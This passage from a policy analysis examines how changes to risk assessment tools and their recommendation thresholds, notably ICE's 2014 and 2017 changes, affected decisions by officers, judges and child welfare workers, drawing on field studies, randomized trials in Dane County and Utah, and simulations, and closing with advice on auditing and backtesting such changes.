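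A higher rating probably made release less likely. In New York, the release rate for people who were not rated low on both scales was 1.4 percent both before and after June 5. After that date, this group almost certainly included people whom the old scoring would have rated low on both. If officers had disregarded the new ratings and released such people as often as before, the group's release rate should have risen. But by then the office was releasing only 4 percent of people who were still rated low on both scales, so the old scoring might not have led to many more releases.

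### Short-run effects and missing information

A comparison around a single date measures an immediate effect, which can fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) used a similar design to study a large Texas county that adopted a risk assessment policy overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, and judges granted 6.5 percent more bonds that required no money, but neither effect lasted longer than two months.

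Releases in New York didn't recover in the same way. The office released 1.4 percent of people in 2018 and about 2 percent in the first nine months of 2019. This may be because, under the Texas policy, judges were supposed to release people they would normally have detained, so they could return to their old habits, whereas ICE's change pushed officers further in a direction they already favored. The Trump administration's enforcement policy also remained in force and could have kept releases low after the immediate effect of the software change faded.

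Without demographic data, Hausman could not test whether the change affected people of some races or nationalities more than others. An average fall from 10 to 5 percent could include a much larger fall for one nationality and none for another.

The results also don't show how much longer people spent in detention, because they cover only ICE's first decision, which an immigration judge can later reverse. Counting bond as release, on the other hand, overstates releases, since some people can't pay. Hausman notes that the New York records don't show who paid. This matters little for 2017, when the New York office allowed bond in only four cases.

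### Applying the result to the 2014 rewrite

The study of the 2017 removal tests whether changing the tool's recommendations changes officers' decisions, but not whether ICE's earlier attempt to match the tool to those decisions also changed them. There are reasons to expect that the earlier attempt had a smaller effect.

ICE's 2014 changes to the tool partly copied decisions that supervisors were already making, so some of the new recommendations did not change the outcome. The changes could harm only people whom supervisors would otherwise have released or allowed bond, and a tool that copied supervisors well would have changed its recommendation for fewer of these people. In 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation for everyone, including people whom supervisors were still releasing.

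The 2014 rules were also harsher for some people and more lenient for others. If officers deferred mainly to recommendations to detain, the harsher changes would have had more effect than the lenient ones. Detention could then have risen overall even if ICE had balanced the two kinds of changes in the rules.

The 2017 result makes it hard to argue that the 2014 changes had no effect. ICE was using the same tool in both years, and supervisors had the final say both times. The 2014 changes could have had no effect only if supervisors were much less responsive to the tool in 2014 than in 2017, or if almost all the recommendations ICE changed were in cases where supervisors had already made up their minds.

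## Field studies from criminal courts, juvenile detention, prisons and child welfare

Judges and child welfare workers also change their decisions when a tool's recommendations change, though usually by less than ICE officers did in 2017. In the studies outside ICE, either officials changed the tool for reasons other than overrides, or the tool stayed the same and researchers studied what people did with it. These studies can show whether a recommendation affects decisions independently of the score behind it, and whether the overrides an agency might want to eliminate were mistakes.

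### Kentucky: a new recommendation for the same score

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The state already scored defendants for the risk that they would miss court or be rearrested, and it did not change the scoring. ICE, by contrast, changed its flight-risk scores and its recommendations together in 2017. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the Kentucky law to measure the effect of the recommendations alone.

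Kentucky's tool scored defendants from 0 to 24 points using twelve yes-or-no questions. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A pretrial officer described the case to a judge by phone and could give the risk level, but not the score. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

One point on a risk score could change the recommendation a judge received. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a scoring table that gives a defendant 7 points for having another case pending. A missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse can add 2 points each, for a total of 13. Having no verified means of support brings the total to 14. After the law took effect, judges received a recommendation to release the defendant with 13 points without money bail, but no recommendation for the one with 14.

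Albright measured how much the gap in release rates between these two groups grew after the law, because the groups already differed in other ways before it. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people who scored 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. Before the law, people just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Afterward they were 12.7 percentage points more likely. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16 percent of people scoring 14 who got such a release, although the 6.5-point figure is rough because it covers less than three months.

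The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation didn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to no less than 4.6 points. Near the cut-off, the recommendation made release without money bail 30 to 40 percent more common.

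Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13, but not toward high-risk defendants. Even among people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero, the share released without money bail rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognize that these people were low risk. Albright explains the change by arguing that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended the release.

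In the earlier formula for the costs of errors, a judge who considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention has a detention threshold of 20 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a wrongful release, the threshold rises to 33 percent. A recommendation to detain can lower the threshold, because a judge who rejects it and turns out to be wrong will look worse than one who had no recommendation. In both cases, the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk stays the same.

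Kentucky judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk," so paperwork probably doesn't explain the result. Part of the explanation might be that judges were responding to the authority of a statute more than to the tool. They might give less weight to a recommendation that an agency writes for itself.

For the hypothetical driver from the first section, ICE's 2014 thresholds replaced a release recommendation with a referral, roughly the reverse of the Kentucky change. If losing a recommendation has the opposite effect from gaining one, he became more likely to be detained even if his supervisor judged his risk the same way as before. The size of the increase is unknown, because the estimate from Kentucky bail judges may not apply to ICE supervisors.

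### What matching the judges would have meant

Kentucky's legislators wanted fewer people in jail, so they set a cut-off that was much more lenient than judges had been. Before the law, 90 percent of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14, but judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing leniency would have been 4.

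The new recommendation made judges considerably more lenient, even though they still required money or detained the defendant in about half of the cases where it applied. By ICE's measure, that was a very poor result. If Kentucky had lowered the cut-off to 4 in response to the overrides, everyone who scored between 4 and 13 would have lost the recommendation, including the people near the old cut-off for whom it had made the largest proportional difference.

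A cut-off of 4 would also have left many overrides, because matching the judges' overall rate of leniency doesn't make the tool's recommendations match their decisions about individual defendants. Before the law, judges had detained or required money bail from about 40 percent of people who scored zero.

### Judges returned to their old habits

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the same law using records of more than a million criminal cases. The law significantly changed the bail that judges set, but pretrial releases rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

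These findings are consistent with Albright's estimate, which averages over the first two years because the data stop in June 2013. The estimate also measures the kind of bail rather than release. Some defendants who no longer had to post money could have afforded it, so the change didn't affect whether they went home. In the Texas county described earlier, a similar policy lost its effect within two months.

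A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to keep low-risk people out of jail and found little or no effect on incarceration in either state. It also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

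If an agency adjusts a tool after this kind of drift, it risks making the drift permanent. Suppose half of the judges in a state return to their old habits and the other half keep following the recommendation to release. Adjusting the tool to match the average decision would withdraw that recommendation for some defendants in every courtroom. The judges who kept following it would then lose their protection from blame for releasing those defendants, and might become harsher too.

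### Virginia: overrides in both directions

In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk tool to identify nonviolent offenders whom judges could divert from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the tool's cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

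Hausman compares override rates by direction in *Risk Assessment as Policy*. The table adds ICE's early figures and an approximate rate for Kentucky calculated from Albright's results.

| Setting | Overrides of the more lenient recommendation | Overrides of the harsher recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, 2012 and 2013 | 33% (release) | 2% (detention without bond) |
| Virginia sentencing | 57% (diversion) | 27% (no diversion) |
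| Another criminal court study | 12% (release) | More than half (detention) |
| Kentucky bail after June 2011 | About half (no money bail) | No such recommendation |

Virginia's judges leaned toward the harsher outcome, as ICE's supervisors did, but they were far more willing than the supervisors were to depart from the tool toward leniency, partly because the law gave them more discretion. The judges in the third row leaned toward release. If officials had adjusted that court's tool to match its judges, it would probably have become more lenient. The side effects of this kind of adjustment therefore depend heavily on whose decisions the agency copies.

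The average also does not show which defendants benefit from overrides. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so Virginia's tool gave them higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so their overrides prevented nearly three quarters of it.

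The results on race are less favorable to the judges. Racial disparities didn't change detectably statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced people with the same score unequally, as described earlier. Forcing judges to follow the tool would have removed the unequal sentencing but left the difference in scores. In simulations, full compliance increased racial disparities slightly, though that result was not robust.

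Virginia saw little benefit to offset either effect. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret the judges' systematic departures from the tool as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Sentences are meant to do more than reduce reoffending, so some of these overrides were disagreements about goals, which better predictions wouldn't resolve.

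A second Virginia tool could lengthen the recommended sentences of high-risk sex offenders but could not shorten any. People just above its cut-off received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average, which the tool's designers did not expect. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

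When sentencing recommendations for violent offenses in Maryland were miscalculated, judges tended to follow those that were too low but discount those that were too high, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. This is another example of deference to leniency, so ICE officers' readiness to follow recommendations to detain, but not to release, may have more to do with ICE and immigration law than with how people generally respond to tools.

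### When overrides make decisions worse

The best argument for discouraging overrides comes from a study of bail judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. Bail is a fair test because the law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a sentencing judge may be right to spare a 19-year-old who later reoffends.

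If most overrides are this poor, an agency has good reason to discourage them. It has equally good reason not to adjust its tool to match them, because copying random choices would make the tool less accurate. The findings support training judges or showing them how their past overrides turned out. They also suggest still letting the 10 percent of judges who did at least as well as the algorithm override it.

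Getting judges to follow a tool's recommendations more often doesn't guarantee better results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a competitive partisan election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, rather than override them. They jailed more people, but pretrial misconduct changed little, so the public saw little benefit. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

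Overrides can also widen racial gaps when a tool makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail. Judges rejected the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in the same state, perhaps because different bail terms don't always change who stays in jail.

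Kentucky could have responded to the unequal overrides by more closely reviewing those that were harsher than the recommendation for Black defendants. It could also have withdrawn the recommendation, which would probably have removed the extra gap, but mainly by making bail harsher for white defendants. Both responses would have reduced overrides and narrowed the gap, but only closer review would have let more Black defendants go home without paying.

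An agency needs to know why its staff override the tool before it can choose between such responses. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, traces pretrial officers' overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. Judges are also concerned about their own standing. A recommendation can protect a judge from blame only if other people find it credible, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

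### Allegheny County: overrides that caught errors

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

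For some time, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the families' records. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown to workers, to test whether workers noticed the errors. The study left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, whereas ICE's published override rate includes mandatory detention.

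Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it marked that way by mistake. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others.

The investigations suggest that the workers were right. When they investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case more than half the time if the score was too low, and 15 percent of the time otherwise. Opening a case is another official's judgment, but it follows a home visit, so it is better evidence than the override alone.

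These results don't show that workers detected the fault. A worker who relied on the phone call and the family's history would have treated the wrongly scored families differently without noticing a problem with the score. Most overrides didn't correct the fault either, since workers also declined to investigate up to a third of the reports that the tool had correctly marked as mandatory. Workers did take the tool into account, though. Before it was in use, they investigated 58 percent of reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterward they investigated 71 percent.

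Pushing for agreement between workers and the tool could have harmed families in two ways. If the county had required workers to follow every mandatory label, it would have investigated all of the wrongly labelled families, including the 43 percent that workers chose not to investigate. If it had instead adjusted the tool to match its workers, it might have lowered the threshold for a mandatory investigation, because workers were investigating many families with middling scores. Correctly scored families would then have faced more investigations, even though the problem was a database query.

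The workers had advantages that officials elsewhere may lack. They could open the original records, which contained the facts the tool had missed, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New hotline workers who have only worked with a score might do worse. Given the wider evidence Green collected, an agency shouldn't assume that its staff would catch errors this well.

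The tool didn't noticeably increase or reduce racial disparities in Allegheny's investigations. *Ghosting the Machine* describes another study of a Pennsylvania child welfare tool, in which workers narrowed the gap between Black and white children by making broader assessments and allowing for the tool's limits. Fewer overrides there would have left a wider gap.

### Override standards in juvenile detention and prisons

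Juvenile detention programs and prison systems often treat the override rate itself as a standard. Juvenile programs that follow the Annie E. Casey Foundation's detention reforms commonly try to keep the rate below about 15 to 20 percent. In US prisons, where staff use scores to assign people to security levels, a common rule of thumb is 5 to 15 percent.

A minimum is useful because an override rate near zero may mean that staff have stopped thinking about the cases. But managers still can't use a range to tell good changes from bad ones. ICE's override rate fell from 21.9 percent, above the prison range, to 7.6 percent, well within it. A manager who looked only at the range would have concluded that ICE had fixed its tool.

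Juvenile detention programs can also relabel overrides. Many have mandatory holds, which require staff to detain a young person for certain offenses whatever the risk score. A program with too many overrides can turn a common reason for overriding into a mandatory hold.

Suppose a program screens 1,000 young people and staff override 200 recommendations to release, 80 of them because of a gun charge. The override rate is 20 percent. If the program makes detention mandatory for gun charges, those 80 young people are still detained, but their cases no longer count as overrides and the rate falls to 12 percent. If staff had been releasing another 40 young people with gun charges because they considered them safe to release, the new rule detains them too. The program then meets its override standard but detains 40 more people than before.

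A program could avoid this by counting harsher and more lenient overrides separately and reporting mandatory holds alongside them. It could also check what happened to the 40 people with gun charges whom staff had released before deciding to detain everyone in similar cases.

### Pennsylvania: a tool that judges ignored

Officials also change tools for reasons unrelated to overrides. Kentucky's legislators wanted to reduce the jail population. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed a new risk tool several times before any judge had used it, in response to public criticism, an outside audit and resistance from probation officers.

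The commission originally planned to show judges a defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. After critics objected that the tool could reinforce racial bias, the commission removed the most controversial parts one at a time. It also began predicting reconviction instead of rearrest, because arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. The auditors recommended raising the cut-off for the high-risk category to make it more accurate, and the commission agreed.

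This last change looks much like ICE's threshold changes, but the commission had evidence of errors rather than a count of disagreements. The audit's projections also assumed that judges would follow the tool completely, but judges did not.

The version that courts began using in July 2020 showed judges "Additional Information" for defendants rated low or high risk, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a fuller report on the defendant before sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine*, based on interviews with judges and other court officials in the state, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it "useless" and "a waste of time." Even judges who supported risk assessment criticized this tool. The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing.

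The people interviewed attributed this partly to the earlier changes, but also to poor communication with judges and differences between counties in how often courts order the reports. When the commission removed what people objected to, it also removed most of what a judge might have used. Because the tool doesn't recommend a sentence, a judge can ignore it without overriding anything, so an override rate would reveal little about it.

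## Controlled experiments and simulations of human response

In the field studies, researchers had to find a comparison after officials had already changed a tool or its recommendations. In a randomized trial, cases are randomly assigned to come with a recommendation or not, so the recommendation is the most likely cause of any clear difference in the decisions. Trials in Wisconsin and Utah both found that judges agreed with a tool's recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it. Neither trial tested a change in a tool's threshold. One simulation did, and its prediction conflicts with how ICE officers behaved in 2017.

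### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula, much like the RCA's decision matrix, turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment.

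In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the community.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge could see it and in 69.9 percent when the judge couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the tool, and seeing the recommendation added only 5.6 percentage points. ICE's override rates come with no such comparison, so readers can't tell from them how much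 of the agreement is deference. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that figure matches the rate for cases in which they did not see it.

The judge required cash bail in about 25 percent of cases both with and without the tool. The tool changed which people had to pay, so an auditor who checked only the overall rate would have missed the effect.

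It is harder to find out whether the judge decided better with the tool, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash would have behaved without that condition. Randomization gets around this. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people in one half and 580 in the other, then 20 more people in the second half had to post cash unnecessarily.

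Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool. Following the tool in every case would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Someone who considers a wrongful release four times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail can't tell from these results whether the judge alone or the tool alone would be better.

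Adjusting this tool to match this judge would have made it more lenient and might have improved it. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same trial to look for scoring and recommendation rules that should produce better overall results, whether or not the judge would agree with them more often.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found a similar shift in decisions. For example, 45 percent of defendants with a score of 5 for new crime received signature bonds when the tool was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. Most of the difference was due to more use of cash bail of $500 or less.

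Yet new crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. They also estimate that the bail decision affected the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. Many people could pay the smaller bail amounts, which may partly explain why days in jail did not change significantly. People whom ICE detains without bond cannot pay for their release, so the Dane County result is weak evidence that a similar shift at ICE would be harmless.

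### A second trial, in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSA trial with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. The judges worked from paper files, without a hearing or argument from either side, so their task was closer to an ICE supervisor's than the Dane County judge's was. The Utah judges were also much harsher than the tool. The table shows how often judges disagreed with each kind of recommendation, based on counts from both trials.

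| Trial | Agreement with the tool | Cash bail despite a recommendation to release without it | Release without cash despite a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool hidden | 70% | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, tool shown | 76% | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, tool hidden | 42% | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, tool shown | 48% | 72% | 16% |

Utah's judges rejected most recommendations to release people without cash bail, as ICE's New York supervisors did in early 2017. Even so, the judges released about 18 percent of all defendants without cash bail when they couldn't see the tool and 24 percent when they could.

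If Utah had judged the tool by its override rate, it would have had good reason to stop the tool from recommending release. When judges saw the tool's recommendations, they disagreed with 52 percent of them. If the tool had recommended cash bail for everyone and the judges had made the same decisions, the override rate would have fallen to 24 percent. But their decisions would probably have changed. If they had decided as they did without the tool, about 5 more defendants in every 100 would have had to post cash. An explicit recommendation for cash bail might have increased that number further.

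Whether the tool improved Utah's decisions depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. The more harmful one considers it, the better the decisions made with the tool look. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score can't distinguish between people whom cash bail would stop from offending and people who would offend with or without it, since both are high risk if released.

### Simulated judges and a lower threshold

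*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate judges whose deference to the tool changes with what they see. Each simulated judge's default is the decision the real judge made. If the tool recommends something else, the simulated judge follows the recommendation with probability *J* and otherwise keeps the default.

To study thresholds, the simulation assumes that judges have a limited capacity to respond to high-risk predictions. In its simplest form,

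*J* = *b* − *a* × *s*,

where *b* is the judge's initial deference, *s* is the share of the judge's cases so far in which the tool displayed a high-risk prediction, and *a* determines how quickly those predictions wear the deference down.

In the invented example below, *a* and *b* are both 0.8 and the judge sees the tool in every case. A lower threshold makes the tool recommend detention for more people, including more people the judge would otherwise release. The table counts only recommendations to detain, per 100 cases.

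| Score at which the tool recommends detention | Recommendations to detain | Of these, judge would otherwise release | *J* | Extra detentions | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 0.56 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 | 0.16 | 8.8 | 46.2 |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 increases detentions, because the tool flags more people the judge would otherwise have released. Lowering it again to 3 reduces them, because the judge rejects most of the advice. A judge whose deference stayed at 0.8 would have detained 44 extra people at a threshold of 3.

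The paper tried all four thresholds but contradicts itself about the results. The main text says that a lower threshold reduced the measured effect on decisions, while the appendix says it increased the effect. The formula allows either result, depending on how many new disagreements the lower threshold creates and how fast deference falls. The simulation is good evidence that the threshold can change the size of the effect under this assumption, but not that it does so in a particular direction.

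Correctness hardly changed across the simulations, with changes in correct decisions typically about a tenth as large as changes in decisions. One likely reason is that the tool's recommendations matched the recorded outcomes only about 54 percent of the time, so following them more or less often would not make many more decisions correct. The data are also poorly suited to measuring correctness. By default they record no misconduct for people the judge did not release on a signature bond, and the simulation never changes anyone's outcome, so it cannot be used to distinguish necessary detentions from unnecessary ones.

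Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many more people lose their freedom. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the person needs before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measures both for 290 volunteers who looked for themes in texts with different kinds of AI help. If *H* is the share of true cases a person identifies and *F* is the share of false cases the person mistakes for true ones, sensitivity is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and the criterion is −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

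Suppose an officer detains 80 percent of the people who would flee and 20 percent of those who wouldn't. After the agency lowers the tool's threshold, those rates rise to 90 and 34 percent. Sensitivity is about 1.7 both times, but the criterion has moved from 0 to −0.43, so the officer is more willing to detain. If half the people would flee, accuracy falls only from 80 to 78 percent, but the officer detains 62 of every 100 people instead of 50.

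The simulation also shows how the Dane County trial could understate the effect of using the tool every day. A judge who sees the tool in half of all cases may stick to a routine that works without it. If the probability that a judge follows the tool in a disagreement is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with the tool, the judge follows it in 40 percent of disagreements during the trial and 60 percent once it is always present. The trial would then understate the effect of everyday use by a third. The original analysis found no sign that earlier cases influenced later ones, but its test could not have detected this problem because it only reordered the cases and left the overall share with the tool unchanged.

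Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The summary of the final report appeared four years later.

### The conflict with ICE

The simulated judge largely stops following recommendations to detain once they become very common, but ICE officers mostly kept following them. After June 2017 the RCA recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and overrides rose only slightly. With the values in the example, *J* would have been below 0.08.

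The assumption about capacity probably suits hospital alarms better than immigration detention. Responding to an alarm takes work, so people ignore some alarms when there are too many. At ICE, the extra work comes from rejecting a recommendation, so frequent recommendations to detain wouldn't overload a supervisor who follows them. The paper notes that research on overloaded decision-makers is mixed, and that some studies find they rely on algorithms more. If detention beds were scarce, ICE officers might behave more like the simulated judges.

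The legal limits on release also explain part of the conflict, since they apply no matter how much officers trust the tool. But if they explained most of it, overrides should have risen noticeably among the people officers could release.

Repeated doubtful recommendations could also affect judges and officers differently. A judge who receives them can conclude that the tool is unreliable. An ICE officer could conclude that headquarters wanted more detention, and each further recommendation to detain would strengthen that impression.

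Blame would have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) develops a theory in which a recommendation changes how much risk an official will accept, much as in Albright's explanation for Kentucky's judges. The effect doesn't depend on the information the recommendation gives about the case, so it could persist even when almost every recommendation is the same. The theory also implies that the best threshold differs between a tool that advises an official and one that decides alone.

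These explanations can all be true at once, but the law and the hierarchy probably matter most, because they are the clearest differences between ICE officers and the judge whose decisions the simulation is based on.

### Defaults, required reasons and onlookers

Experiments with volunteers can isolate single features of a decision screen. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tests a preselected option and an obstacle to choosing the alternative, both of which resemble features of a scoring tool. The odds of refusing were about twice as high when the website preselected "Do Not Agree" and about two and a half times as high when it made agreeing harder. If 30 percent of people would otherwise refuse, these changes would raise the share to roughly 46 and 52 percent, respectively.

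People who faced the obstacle reported feeling more in control, so an agency can't rely on asking officers whether they feel free to override a tool. But most people care little about cookies, and an officer deciding whether to detain someone has more reason to resist a nudge.

ICE requires a written reason only from supervisors who depart from the recommendation. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports an experiment in which 129 students each considered eight AI suggestions for their writing. Of these students, 64 had to write a brief reason whenever they accepted or rejected a suggestion, while the other 65 chose without giving one. Requiring a reason for either choice makes agreeing take about as much effort as disagreeing. At ICE, such a rule would remove the extra effort of an override, but supervisors would have to write a reason in every case.

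Being watched may also affect how people use advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studies people's concern about how they look to others when nothing material depends on it. Participants made a choice about an image, saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85 percent of the time, and could then switch to its answer. The experimenters warned them that the AI might miss images that look easy, because earlier research shows that people may overreact to a single poor recommendation. An ICE officer's onlookers include a supervisor with power over the officer's career. If that supervisor favors detention, the officer may look better by following the tool.

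### From volunteers and judges to supervised officers

Laboratory studies of risk scores find modest effects. *Man and machine* describes one in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Many of these studies recruit members of the public online and give them short, tidy case summaries, while judges must sort through police reports, victims' statements and other material that may be irrelevant. Participants in some experiments also learned immediately whether each prediction was right, which probably made them perform better than they would in a courtroom.

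Evidence from real agencies has different weaknesses. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial disparities, but it also found few high-quality studies.

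*Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too heavily on algorithms. That seems fair for the judges it covers, but the review is about criminal justice, and its conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone about ICE, because judges can reject a tool without a superior's approval. The review also counts the Dane County result as null, but that describes errors and outcomes, and the judge's decisions did change.

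Experiments with volunteers can show that a default or an obstacle is enough to change a choice when the facts stay the same, but not how large the effect would be for an officer who has a caseload, a supervisor and legal limits on whom to release. Simulations can't test their assumptions about how judges respond, because the researcher chose them. *J* falls with every high-risk prediction only because the formula makes it fall. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a wider range of responses, including defying a recommendation, but it also simplifies its analysis by assuming that people either comply with the recommendation or ignore it.

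The trials with real judges are a better guide to ICE, but they tested the effect of showing judges the tool, not of changing its thresholds. Because of ICE's hierarchy, its officers would probably respond to a threshold change more strongly than these judges would, at least if the change favored detention.

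## Auditing a change before and after it takes effect

An agency that moves a tool's threshold has to measure the effect itself. It can do much of this in advance by running the new rules on past cases to see whose recommendation changes, but it can measure how officers respond only after the change takes effect. It can never fully measure whether it is detaining the right people, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

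### Recording the version and the reason

To start an audit, the agency should log the change before testing anything. The entry should give the old and new value of each weight, threshold and matrix cell, the date each office will switch, and the name of the official who approved the change. ICE's scoring spreadsheet recorded the values well, but not the evidence behind them.

The entry should record whether the change corrects a legal error, responds to outcome data, adds a missing fact or brings the tool closer to officers' judgments. The agency should record this reason before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever reason fits them. Each change needs its own reason, because a large rewrite can combine an obvious correction with a harsher threshold that no evidence supports.

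Green proposes a stricter procedure for adopting a tool. The agency would have to justify the tool in writing, show evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective, publish the justification, and wait for public review and approval. Requiring this for every later edit would go too far. For example, a long public review would have delayed ICE's correction for people in expedited removal. Public review makes more sense for changes that alter many people's recommendations, which the agency can identify with a backtest.

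### Backtesting on past cases

A backtest runs the old and new versions of a tool on the same past cases, so any difference in the recommendations comes from the rules, not from changes in arrest patterns or enforcement policy.

The agency should use the facts as they stood when the officer made the original assessment and report mandatory detention cases separately. It should test the whole package of changes as well as each change alone, because some people, like the man with the cocaine conviction, are affected only by a combination. If the agency used last year's cases to choose the new weights, it should run the backtest on more recent cases, because weights usually match the decisions they were chosen to fit better than they match new ones.

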